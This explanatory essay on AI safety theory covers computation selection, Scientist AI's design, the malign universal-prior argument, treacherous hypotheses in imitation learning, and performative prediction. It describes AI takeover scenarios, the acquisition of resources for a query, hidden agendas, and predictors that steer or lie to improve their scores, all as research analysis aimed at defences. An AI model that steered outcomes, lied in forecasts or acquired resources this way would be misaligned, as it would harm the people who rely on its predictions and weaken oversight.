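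Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to prepare a rescue. Preparing costs 4 million dollars, and a failure without preparation costs 10 million. At a failure probability of 0.30, waiting has an expected cost of 3 million, so the regulator waits. After the depositor simulation, the regulator either waits at 0.1, for an expected cost of 1 million, or prepares at 0.5, for a cost of 4 million. The average cost is 2.5 million, so the simulation saves 0.5 million before subtracting the cost of running it. The interest rate simulation saves nothing, because the regulator would wait at both 0.28 and 0.32.

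Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat this as a decision problem of its own. The state $s$ is the list of results so far. At each step, the program either runs another computation at cost $c$ or stops and takes the action that now looks best. If $\mu_i(s)$ is the expected utility of action $i$ given those results, and $s'$ is the list with one more result, then the value of one more computation is

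$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mu_i(s')\big] - \max_i \mu_i(s) - c.$$

A program that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early. Suppose each of two simulations would move the estimate up or down by 0.06. One simulation can't raise the estimate to 0.4, where the regulator would prepare a rescue, so running only one has no value. Running both raises the estimate to 0.42 a quarter of the time, which saves 0.05 million on average.

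A program that chooses computations in this way is planning, but the effects it plans for are changes in its own beliefs. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explicitly defines its version of the problem this way, with beliefs as the states and computations that have no external effects.

### When accuracy is the only goal

The regulator's costs make this a decision about the world. A pure predictor needs a different utility, and the natural choice is the log score, which is the log of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the predictor's belief is $p$, it maximizes its expected score by reporting $p$, and the maximum is minus the entropy of $p$. The value of a computation, not counting the compute it uses, is then the expected reduction in entropy.

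At a probability of 0.30, the entropy is 0.611 nats. After the depositor simulation it is either 0.325 or 0.693 nats, which averages 0.509, so the expected reduction is 0.102 nats. The expected reduction from the interest rate simulation is only 0.001 nats. If both simulations take the same amount of compute, the program runs the depositor simulation.

The two utilities can differ. If preparing a rescue cost 6 million instead of 4 million, the regulator would wait even at a probability of 0.5, so the depositor simulation would be worthless to the regulator but still worth 0.102 nats to the predictor.

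The choice of simulation can affect the regulator's decision even when every estimate is honest. With the original costs, the regulator prepares a rescue half the time after the depositor simulation and never after the interest rate simulation. A selector scored by the number of rescues could therefore raise or lower that number through its choice of simulation alone. A selector scored by entropy runs the depositor simulation in either case, and would still do so if the regulator's costs changed.

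A program that chooses computations also needs a penalty for each one, or it would continue as long as any computation had even a slight expected benefit. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. Perfect information about whether the bank will fail is worth 0.611 nats. If the designer sets the penalty at 0.01 nats per simulation, the predictor will run at most 61.1 simulations on average.

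A program can spend much longer than average on a single question. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, a program chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the best policy is to keep simulating whenever successes and failures are nearly balanced, which can last for any length of time.

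### A controller inside the search

Choosing computations further complicates Demski's distinction between selection and control. In *Selection vs Control*, he argues that a good search contains a controller. The controller's target is to find good candidates quickly, and every choice matters because the program can't recover the processing power it uses on an evaluation. The controller may even have a model of which regions contain good candidates and search that model for the most informative point to test.

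How much control a search needs depends on how much computation each evaluation takes. If evaluations take almost none, a program can check every candidate and needs no skill in choosing. If they take so much that the program can't run any, it has to commit to one candidate without testing it, which Demski regards as pure control. A general predictor is somewhere in between, because it can score any one theory but only a tiny fraction of all theories.

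One participant in an online discussion of such systems objected to describing prediction this way. They argued that an ordinary sequence predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to increase accuracy, rather than looking for the actions that would make it most accurate. The person they were answering agreed, but replied that highly capable agents seem to need to search over steps of reasoning, as people do when they work on hard abstract problems. The same person also warned that the part that chooses the steps could bias the learning process to make its own choices look good.

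The objection holds for many of the programs in earlier sections. A basic Metropolis sampler draws its proposals from a fixed distribution, and a network that answers in one pass does the same arithmetic for every question. But some older inference programs do choose which computations to run. Horvitz's system Protos, described in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, had a component that decided how precisely to infer probabilities and when to stop computing and act.

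Choosing computations also takes computation. Even dividing a fixed amount of time among programs that work on separate problems is NP-complete, so practical systems rely on shortcuts such as looking one step ahead or learning from experience which computations tend to help. With a learned shortcut, the comparison of options happens during training, as in amortized inference, and the predictor doesn't repeat it at run time.

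### The Explainer

Scientist AI's Explainer is a learned shortcut of this kind. It generates intermediate statements for hard questions, and may also generate a description of how the statements depend on each other. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, samples sets of truth values from those probabilities, and averages its answers to the question across the sets.

Suppose the Predictor's quick answer to whether the bank will fail was 0.20, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the bank has hidden losses". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.25. It puts the chance of failure at 0.75 if the statement is true and 0.15 if false. With enough draws, the average approaches 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15, or 0.30. The quick answer was too low to fit the Predictor's own judgments about hidden losses.

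Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. This is accurate if the Predictor is consistent, because the laws of probability then give the same average for any set of statements. The choice matters only to the extent that the Predictor gives inconsistent probabilities or takes too few samples. But the Explainer exists because a real Predictor will do both, and an Explainer that never produced a statement about hidden losses could leave the answer at 0.20.

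One of the paper's requirements limits such omissions. If a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. So if a question mentions a newspaper report of hidden losses, the Predictor has to consider whether the losses exist, not just why a newspaper might report them. During training, these statements also give the Predictor practice in judging facts that the data never show directly.

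Like the variational optimizer, the Explainer can count as a decision-maker if the goal is accuracy within the computation. Its job doesn't require it to prefer one outcome for the bank over another.

### From simulations to experiments

The same method of choosing can extend from computations to actions that involve the outside world.

| Choice | What a good result depends on | Effect outside the computation |
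|---|---|---|
| Which explanation to score next | The explanation's fit | Time and energy |
| Which simulation to run | What the model implies | Time and energy |
| Which database to read | Facts already recorded | Perhaps an entry in a log |
| Which experiment to run | How the world responds | The intervention |
| Which question to ask someone | How the person responds | What the person learns or suspects |
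| Whether to obtain more computing power | What later computations find | Control over the machines |

Even the first two choices have some outside effect. As *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out, computations and external actions may draw on the same time and energy. But simulating a bank run takes no more time or energy than simulating a quiet month, whereas causing a bank run is very expensive.

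Hay and colleagues use this difference to criticize a common method of choosing simulations in game-playing programs. The method comes from *bandit problems*, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them and loses money on the bad ones. So it avoids simulating moves that look poor, even though a bad move does no harm in a simulation. They modified a Go program to choose its first simulated moves by the value of the information and to save unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against the bandit version.

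Unlike running a simulation, reading a database brings in new evidence. The result depends on the state of the world, but the program doesn't have to change anything to get it. An experiment's score also depends on changes in the world, because the information comes from the effects of what the experimenter does.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without reinforcement learning agents. A scaffold could list possible experiments, use the predictor to estimate how likely each result is under each explanation, and calculate how much information each experiment is expected to provide. The explanations for the fall in deposits were seasonal withdrawals (probability 0.20), a rival's interest rate (0.48) and a rumor (0.32). The bank could offer a higher rate at ten branches for a week. If this slows withdrawals with probability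 0.9 when the rival is the cause and 0.1 otherwise, the test is expected to provide 0.37 nats of information.

A more informative experiment would be to close ten branches for a day without explanation. Suppose this sets off a run with probability 0.99 if customers have heard the rumor and 0.01 if they haven't. The experiment would yield 0.57 nats of information, so a scaffold that considers only information would choose it despite a 32 percent chance of a run. It would do so without having harm to the bank as a goal, because its score leaves out the harm. The scaffold needs a separate limit on damage, the kind of check Scientist AI's guardrail is meant to provide.

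The problem is worse when the question is about the future. If the scaffold scores actions by how much they reduce the entropy of "will the bank fail this year?", an action that makes failure certain gets the full 0.611 nats, the same as perfect knowledge. The score rewards controlling the answer as much as learning it. Asking about the cause of last month's fall is safer, because no experiment can change it. For questions about the future, the designer could score information about what would happen if nobody ran the experiment.

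Asking people questions has both problems. Asking depositors about the bank's solvency can spread the rumor the question was meant to investigate. If the score rewards answers that appear to settle the matter, a learned selector may come to favor leading questions, because people answer them more confidently.

Unlike the other items, computing power provides no information by itself. It is valuable only for the computations it makes possible later, so acquiring it is an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense.

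### Whether a limit per query is enough

In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues allow the system to use tools under three conditions. A tool call must reduce approximation error on the current query, its result must enter the Predictor only as information to condition on, and the call must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If a learned component chooses the calls, it must be judged on improvement in the training objective, not on effects in the world. Any imported document first goes through the step that separates claims from facts.

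It is unclear what counts as error in the first condition. Approximation error is the gap between the Predictor's answer and the exact posterior. A simulation can narrow that gap, but a new document changes the posterior. The system in the paper is clearly meant to import documents, so "error" presumably has to include uncertainty that only new evidence can remove. But then a harmful experiment could also meet the first condition. The paper doesn't resolve this, because it leaves the design of tool-using agents outside its scope.

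The condition's effect on resources depends on whether it applies to each call or to the whole series of calls for a query. Renting a cluster of computers does not reduce error by itself, so applying the condition strictly to each call would forbid it. That would also forbid downloading a file for another program to read, so designers have a reason to apply the condition to the whole series instead.

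Under the looser rule, a hard query can justify acquiring resources. Suppose the predictor's own machines would reduce the entropy by 0.10 nats and a rented cluster would reduce it by 0.40. A selector that accounts for costs would rent the cluster at any price below the difference of 0.30 nats. At a price of 1 nat, the cluster wouldn't be worth renting for one query, but it would be for a hundred similar ones, where the total gain is 30 nats. A per-query limit therefore removes the incentive to invest for later queries, but not the incentive to obtain resources for the current one.

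Even the first of these effects requires that nothing useful carries over. In the Go program, unused simulations did carry over, so using one meant giving up what it would have contributed on a later turn. Carry-over could also affect training. If a cluster rented for one query remains available for the next, designers who compare versions of a tool selector by their average accuracy over a month will favor a version that rents early, even though they score each query separately.

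Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that pursuing accuracy, like pursuing any persistent goal, could lead a capable system to acquire resources. They reply that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and that it keeps no memory between queries. Both points concern the Predictor, but a learned tool selector gets its results from real calls, and a rented cluster can persist even if no one remembers it. Their requirement that the scaffold choose by explicit, audited criteria is more relevant here, because an auditor can check that those criteria ban acquiring resources.

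A more direct safeguard is a fixed limit on computation that the selector can't change, on machines that return to the same state after every query. This limit will reduce accuracy somewhat, because the best number of computations for a single question can be far above the average.

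## Predicting agents and considering hypotheses that contain them

A predictor sometimes has to forecast other people's decisions. Suppose a bank asks whether a rival will raise its interest rate on deposits next month. The rival expects a profit of $10 million if it keeps its rate and $12 million if it raises the rate by a quarter point. A half-point raise would bring in $14 million if the bank ignored it, but the bank would match it, and the rival would then make only $9 million. To forecast the choice, the predictor has to plan, which here means listing the rival's options, working out the bank's response to each, and scoring the results by the rival's profit.

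To make a forecast, the predictor assigns probabilities to different possible rivals and plans on behalf of each. It might give 0.6 to a rival that seeks profit and thinks ahead, which would choose the quarter point. It might give 0.2 to one that seeks profit but overlooks the bank's response, and 0.2 to one that wants to weaken the bank by forcing it into an expensive match. Both of these would choose the half point, so the forecast is 0.6 for a quarter point and 0.4 for a half. The predictor also uses each plan as a likelihood, so if the rival then raises its rate by half a point, the probability that it wants to weaken the bank goes up from 0.2 to 0.5.

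Chess shows the difference between using a plan this way and acting on it. Suppose White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. A predictor of a grandmaster's next move has to find the sacrifice and give it a high probability. A predictor of a beginner's next move may also find it but give it a probability of only 0.02, whereas a chess engine would play the sacrifice in either game.

*Safety from Honesty* distinguishes predicting what agents will do from making predictions in order to influence what happens. In the bank example, the rival's options are ranked by the rival's profit, but only accuracy determines how good the forecast is. The rival's planning doesn't make the predictor an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because the forecast would change with the rival's best plan even if nobody read the forecast.

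### Asking for the plan and following it

The barrier disappears if the rival's managers ask what a skilled bank would do in their position and do it, because the same search then determines what the rival does.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a reward function. One concern is that sampling high-probability plans may resemble maximizing a reward. Another is that a goal may be hard to reach within the safety rules, which favors plans that exploit gaps in those rules. For example, if the bank asks for a plan that is almost certain to stop withdrawals without breaking the law, few ordinary plans qualify, but a plan to schedule unnecessary maintenance on the bank's website whenever withdrawals pick up might.

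A lot depends on whose plan the user asks for. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), consider systems that predict what a human would do and then do it. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. This is a good argument when the question is about ordinary people, but it gives little reassurance when the question is about an agent more capable than any human, or assumes a success no human has ever achieved.

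### The universal-prior argument

The predictor's hypotheses about its data can also contain agents. One explanation for the rumor about the bank is that a trader started it to profit from a fall in the share price. This hypothesis contains an agent with a harmful goal, and considering it helps the predictor forecast the next rumor. The trader cares about the share price and may not know that the predictor exists. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger case, in which the agents inside a hypothesis care about the prediction itself.

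The argument concerns the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains that it covers all programs that output a string and gives shorter programs more weight. There is no limit on how long a program may run. A predictor that starts from this prior keeps the programs whose output matches its data so far and forecasts whatever they output next. Christiano's argument then goes roughly as follows:

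1. A short program can describe a universe with simple physics. If it runs long enough, intelligent beings may appear in that universe.
2. The beings discover how simple their physics is. They realize that someone elsewhere may be running their universe as one of many programs, in order to make predictions.
3. They look for places in their universe that such a program might read its output from, and they arrange to control what is there. This may cost them very little.
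4. They imagine other worlds in which people use predictions for important decisions. They pick one at random and broadcast the data its people would have recorded. In some programs, they happen to pick our world.
5. Those programs match our data, so the predictor keeps them.
6. At a well-chosen moment, the beings broadcast something false. The users act on it and do something that serves the beings, such as building an AI that takes control on their behalf.

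In the bank example, such a program would predict deposits perfectly for years, and then forecast a quiet month when a regulator was about to decide on a rescue. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks it possible, but not likely, that the argument is correct for the advanced AI systems people will actually build.

### What extra length costs

Bengio and colleagues gave two replies in 2025, though they also called for more research on the threat. The first is that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and longer theories get lower prior probability. Adding 10 bits of "agentic instructions" lowers a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits.

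This penalty is a one-time cost, whereas better predictions earn something on every observation. If a theory is $\Delta L$ bits longer than its competitor and predicts each of $n$ observations $g$ bits better, its posterior odds against the competitor are

$$2^{\,ng - \Delta L}.$$

Suppose one theory is 50 bits longer than another but predicts each observation 0.1 bit better, meaning that it assigns each observation a probability about 7 percent higher.

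| Observations | Gain from better predictions | Cost of extra length | Odds for the longer theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 bits | 50 bits | 1 to about $10^{12}$ |
| 500 | 50 bits | 50 bits | Even |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 50 bits | About $10^{15}$ to 1 |

Penalizing longer hypotheses therefore can't by itself keep agents out of a posterior, and it shouldn't keep out ordinary agents. A theory of the bank that includes a scheming trader is longer than one without, but it should be preferred if it predicts the rumors better.

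If a hidden agenda affects the output only at the moment of betrayal, then until that moment the theory containing it predicts exactly as well as the same theory without it. However much data comes in before then, the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to 1,024, because the agenda takes ten extra bits to describe. Other agendas of the same length add to the total. If three of the 1,024 possible ten-bit additions described a harmful agenda, together they would have 3/1,024 of the original theory's weight.

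The second reply by Bengio and colleagues is stronger than the first because its penalty grows with the data. Their predictor has limited computation, and a theory that uses some of it to plan a takeover has less left for predicting. If this worsens the theory's predictions by only 0.0001 bit per observation, it will be 100 bits behind after a million observations. The reply is weaker if the agenda needs hardly any computation until it is time to act, for example because the agent only checks now and then whether an important decision is near.

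Limited computation also rules out the literal version of Christiano's story, since no real predictor can simulate a universe until civilizations appear. Bengio and colleagues similarly point out that the equations of quantum mechanics describe large molecules in principle, but solving them takes more computation than a predictor has, so it will use the approximations of chemistry instead.

### Could the agents earn their length?

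The beings in Christiano's story would have to predict our data better than some shorter theory without them. Cohen and Hutter argue that they can't, because a theory can always leave them out. The beings choose what to broadcast by sampling from some distribution over important worlds that they could exploit. A program could sample from the same distribution directly and make the same predictions before any betrayal, without having to describe beings who decide to do this. Cohen and Hutter add that the scheme would take a lot of resources, that the beings could never check whether it worked, and that intelligence doesn't make anyone likely to attempt it.

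They also reject one of the argument's premises, that an honest program's length gives other explanations of a data stream a chance to compete. An honest program has to describe a world and then specify where in that world the data come from, and specifying the location takes many bits. But the beings have to pick the same world and location, so each extra bit in the honest program's description makes them correspondingly less likely to pick correctly.

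A further objection is that a hypothesis of this kind would deserve belief if it really were the simplest explanation. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) says he was skeptical of the argument for this reason. If a proper prior gives serious weight to being in a simulation whose operators will interfere, then we should take that possibility seriously too, and it isn't really an attack. Wyeth has since changed his mind to some extent.

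Christiano responded to a related objection in the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Christiano wrote that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer will probably reason about which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and attend to those. That doesn't mean reality works that way. A prior over programs may therefore favor something we have no reason to believe in, just because it is a compact way to produce good predictions.

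Removing the agent makes a theory shorter only if the agent's knowledge is easy to write down without the agent. With unlimited computation, that knowledge may be hard to write down, because a short program could produce reasoners who then work out a very long prediction method. With a realistic amount of computation, the remaining candidate is a compact reasoning procedure that learns quickly from data. Such a procedure could easily gain 100 bits over 1,000 observations, but the gain would come from its reasoning, and a version without goals of its own would gain just as much. Agentic hypotheses have the advantage only if goals make a reasoner shorter to describe or better at predicting, and neither side has shown whether they do.

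### A posterior with a malicious agent in it

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a reply that doesn't depend on length. A posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because conditioning on data gives it no objective for its own outputs. They argue that if such a model dominated, asking the predictor to explain the data would reveal it. The system would also become more cautious, because a theory that correctly describes a malicious agent assigns a high probability to the harm that agent does.

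The reply works well for the trader. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to there being a trader who is trying to cause a run, and the chance of a run is 0.6 if the trader exists and 0.05 otherwise. The predicted probability of a run is then 0.435, and a guardrail would probably block anything that made a run more likely.

It works less well for Christiano's beings, because they control what their hypothesis predicts. Suppose their program has 99 percent of the posterior and outputs a probability of 0.001 for a run, while the honest theories give 0.30. The weighted average is then about 0.004, so the guardrail lets everything through. The posterior still has no goal, but agents with a goal have largely determined its prediction. The defense here has to come from keeping the weight of such programs small or from noticing them in the explanations. Scientist AI's format may help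 with noticing them, because its theories are causal, and a theory in which the data has a hidden author would have to include that author among the causes.

Bengio and colleagues treat a malicious process hidden in the network's weights as a separate problem, which they address by bounding how often training produces dangerous predictors. Any false reassurances from such a process would depart from the posterior.

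### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

Another approach is to accept that some of the leading hypotheses may be treacherous and to limit what they can do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this approach to a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. Such a system predicts an action and then carries it out, which is the risky case described earlier.

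The system keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and ranks them by weight. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action $a$, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

$$P(\text{do } a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}} \pi(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}} \pi(a).$$

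Here $\Pi^{\alpha}$ is the set of models the system treats as plausible, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that model $\pi$ gives to the action. When the models disagree, the actions' minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and the system lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability.

Suppose the system imitates a loan officer, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and three models remain. The third is treacherous.

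| Model | Weight | Approve | Refuse | Pay out without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian average would pay out without checks 9 percent of the time. This system never does so on its own, and it asks the loan officer 90 percent of the time. If the officer approves the loan, the third model's weight drops to 0.008, which is too low for the system to consider it. For the next similar application, the minimums are 0.65 and 0.25, and the system asks only 10 percent of the time.

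As long as the true model is in the set, the system never gives an action of its own more probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator, within a bound, and that the probability of asking falls toward zero. The guarantee covers irreversible mistakes because they don't assume that the environment ever resets. The proof assumes that the true model has some prior weight. Designers have to estimate that weight, and the paper advises setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below it.

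In a toy example, the demonstrator picks restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The system started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it requested help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so the system requested help with about 4 percent of recommendations.

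### How many questions the method needs

Half a million models is very few. Commenting on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a hard case with $N$ equally probable models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad model differs from the rest. Nobody knows in advance which decision is which, so the system has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to one over the prior probability of the correct model. Christiano suggested that this probability could be below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a full model of a human.

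Cohen replied that this case is far-fetched. Most wrong models are wrong about nearly everything, so ordinary data would quickly eliminate them. After that, the important quantity is the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the correct model's. Christiano had already said that this ratio could make the whole approach fail.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a variant that makes the role of the ratio explicit. Suppose that every model is deterministic, the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$, and the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$. The system gives an answer only if the models that predict it outweigh the others by more than $\epsilon$, or if all remaining models predict it. Treacherous models can't create such a lead alone, so the honest models would have given the same answer. The number of questions is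 roughly $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/\delta$, which is on the order of 100 when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.0001$.

Christiano agreed that this settles the question for deterministic humans but thought the ratio $\epsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. A ratio of $2^{100}$ would give the treacherous models an initial advantage of 100 bits in the earlier calculation. He also expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so running enough hypotheses to compare them would multiply the computation needed.

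The method is also harder to apply to a pure predictor. The loan officer can say what they would do, but nobody can say today whether the bank will fail next year. If the predictor's hypotheses disagree about whether the bank will fail, it can only withhold its answer or report the disagreement.

### What guides the search for hypotheses

Agreement among the hypotheses means little if the correct one was never considered. Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes a system that can weigh every hypothesis in the class, but a practical predictor needs some process to choose which hypotheses to consider. If that process had goals of its own, it could produce agreement by leaving out the hypotheses that would disagree.

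Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument of this kind, which they trace to a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the argument, one component of a predictor chooses what to compute, with the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources. The component will therefore notice this and try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that control is useful mainly for long-term goals, whereas making a single accurate prediction is a short-term goal. Their main reply is that the attention director would have no reason to think it could take control of anything. Every effect it has observed happened inside the computation, before the answer came out, and the simplest model that explains those effects covers only the computation. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would need an extra component, and there is no evidence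 for one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the attention director needs more than a good predictor's model of the Earth, even if that model includes the computer the predictor runs on. The model describes what the computer actually does. To compare options, the attention director would also need to know what would happen if the computer did something else.

This reply is fairly convincing, but only for a sealed computation. A component that also chooses experiments constantly gets data on how the outside world responds to its choices, so the simplest model of its own effects already includes the world.

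## Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can affect the world without running experiments, because people read its answers. Suppose a newspaper publishes the predictor's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this year. If the figure is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it is 0.5 or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.98. The table gives each answer's *log loss*, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

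| Published probability of failure | Actual probability after publication | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.441 |
| 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.519 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 |

Two of these answers, 0.10 and 0.98, are *self-consistent*, meaning that each matches the probability of failure that results from publishing it. Both are accurate, but the expected loss for 0.98 is less than a third of that for 0.10, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. If the developers try several versions of the predictor and keep the one with the lowest loss in use, they will tend to keep one whose published prediction of failure causes the failure.

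The formula for the score hasn't changed, but once an answer influences the facts used to grade it, prediction error becomes a *world-directed target*, a score that depends on what the system's output causes in the world.

A posterior computed from fixed past data does not favor either answer. If the data cover both calm years and bank runs, the probability of failure is 0.10 for a bank with a reassuring published forecast and 0.98 for a bank with an alarming one. The alarming forecast is easier to get right, but Bayes' rule does not take that into account. However, the question "will the bank fail?" then has no single answer until someone decides which forecast to publish.

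### Performative risk and retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a lender's model predicts that a loan applicant will default, so the lender charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an election forecast is performative if voters react to it.

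Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of outcomes that results from using the model, and $\ell$ for the loss. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The settings appear twice because they determine both the prediction and the outcomes used to score it. A *performatively optimal* model minimizes this whole expression. A *performatively stable* model only has to be the best fit to the outcomes its own use produces, with those outcomes held fixed.

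One of the paper's examples, restated for loans, shows how stable and optimal predictions differ. Suppose the chance that a certain kind of applicant defaults is 0.6 plus a fifth of the predicted chance. The stable prediction is 0.75, because predicting 0.75 makes the chance 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. If predictions are scored by squared error, the optimal prediction is 0.83, although the resulting default rate is only 0.77. Predicting 0.83 overstates the default rate, but it also makes defaults more predictable by raising that rate from 0.75 to 0.77, and the expected error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

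A lender that retrains its model on each year's outcomes converges to the stable prediction. If it first predicts a default rate of 0.70, the actual rate would be 0.74, then 0.748 after retraining, and so on toward 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

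In the bank example, the depositors' reaction jumps at 0.5, and where retraining settles depends on the starting prediction. A model that starts at 0.30 moves to 0.10, and one that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.98. An uninformed first guess of 0.5 would therefore cause a run, even though nothing in the procedure favors runs. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable points can converge on the point with the highest performative risk. That isn't always bad for the people affected. Depositors would prefer 0.10 to 0.98, even though 0.10 has the higher loss.

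In a later survey also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways a predictor can reduce its loss. It can do so by *learning* to match the outcomes better or by *steering* them toward something easier to match. They also review *performative power*, a measure of how much a platform can steer people through its predictions. A forecast has no such power if nobody reads it but may have a lot if it is widely read, so a predictor that was harmless in the laboratory could begin to steer just because it became popular.

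### What accuracy scores reward

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who reports its true probabilities gets the best expected score. Standard proofs of this property assume that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They count a report as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after making it.

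They also use a bank run as an example, but their depositors react gradually. If the published probability is $p$, the bank fails with probability

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under log loss, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.325. The best-scoring report is about 0.97, with an expected loss of 0.252. It raises the chance of failure to about 0.94 and still overstates it.

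Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one self-consistent report in which a different report scores better. They also prove that if the world's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random reactions, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10 on average.

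Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the best report as close to self-consistent as desired, as long as the outcome doesn't respond too abruptly to the prediction. But the rule must then penalize errors exponentially more in some parts of the scale than in others. For three or more outcomes, no scoring rule achieves this. Even for yes-or-no questions, the rule still favors either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. A designer could choose a rule that favors the lowest probability of failure, but that would build a preference for the bank's survival into a score meant to measure accuracy.

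Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the preference in another way. Expected squared error has two parts. If the published probability is $p$ and the resulting probability is $f$, it equals

$$(p - f)^2 + f(1 - f).$$

The second part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and a forecaster can reduce it by steering the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an estimate of the first part alone. Every self-consistent answer then gets an expected score of zero, so 0.10 and 0.98 tie. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a bank usually fails only once, so a designer would have to pool similar banks.

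Boeken and colleagues also consider conditional forecasts. The predictor could give the bank a 0.98 probability of failing if depositors run and a 0.10 probability if they don't. If the forecast affects the bank only by causing or preventing a run, both numbers are correct whatever the newspaper prints.

An ordinary accuracy score can still reward lying in conditional forecasts, because only one of the conditions will occur. Suppose a regulator asks about two rescue plans, one of which saves the bank half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and then adopts the plan with the better forecast. An honest predictor has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it claims that the better plan works only 20 percent of the time, the regulator adopts the worse plan, the false claim is never tested, and the expected error drops to 0.19. These numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues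 adapt from earlier work. One remedy they discuss is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, but this makes the forecaster's interest in the outcome explicit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

### Steering by selection

These results describe a forecaster that finds the best-scoring report, but they don't show whether ordinary training would find it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up that behavior even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays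 the same.

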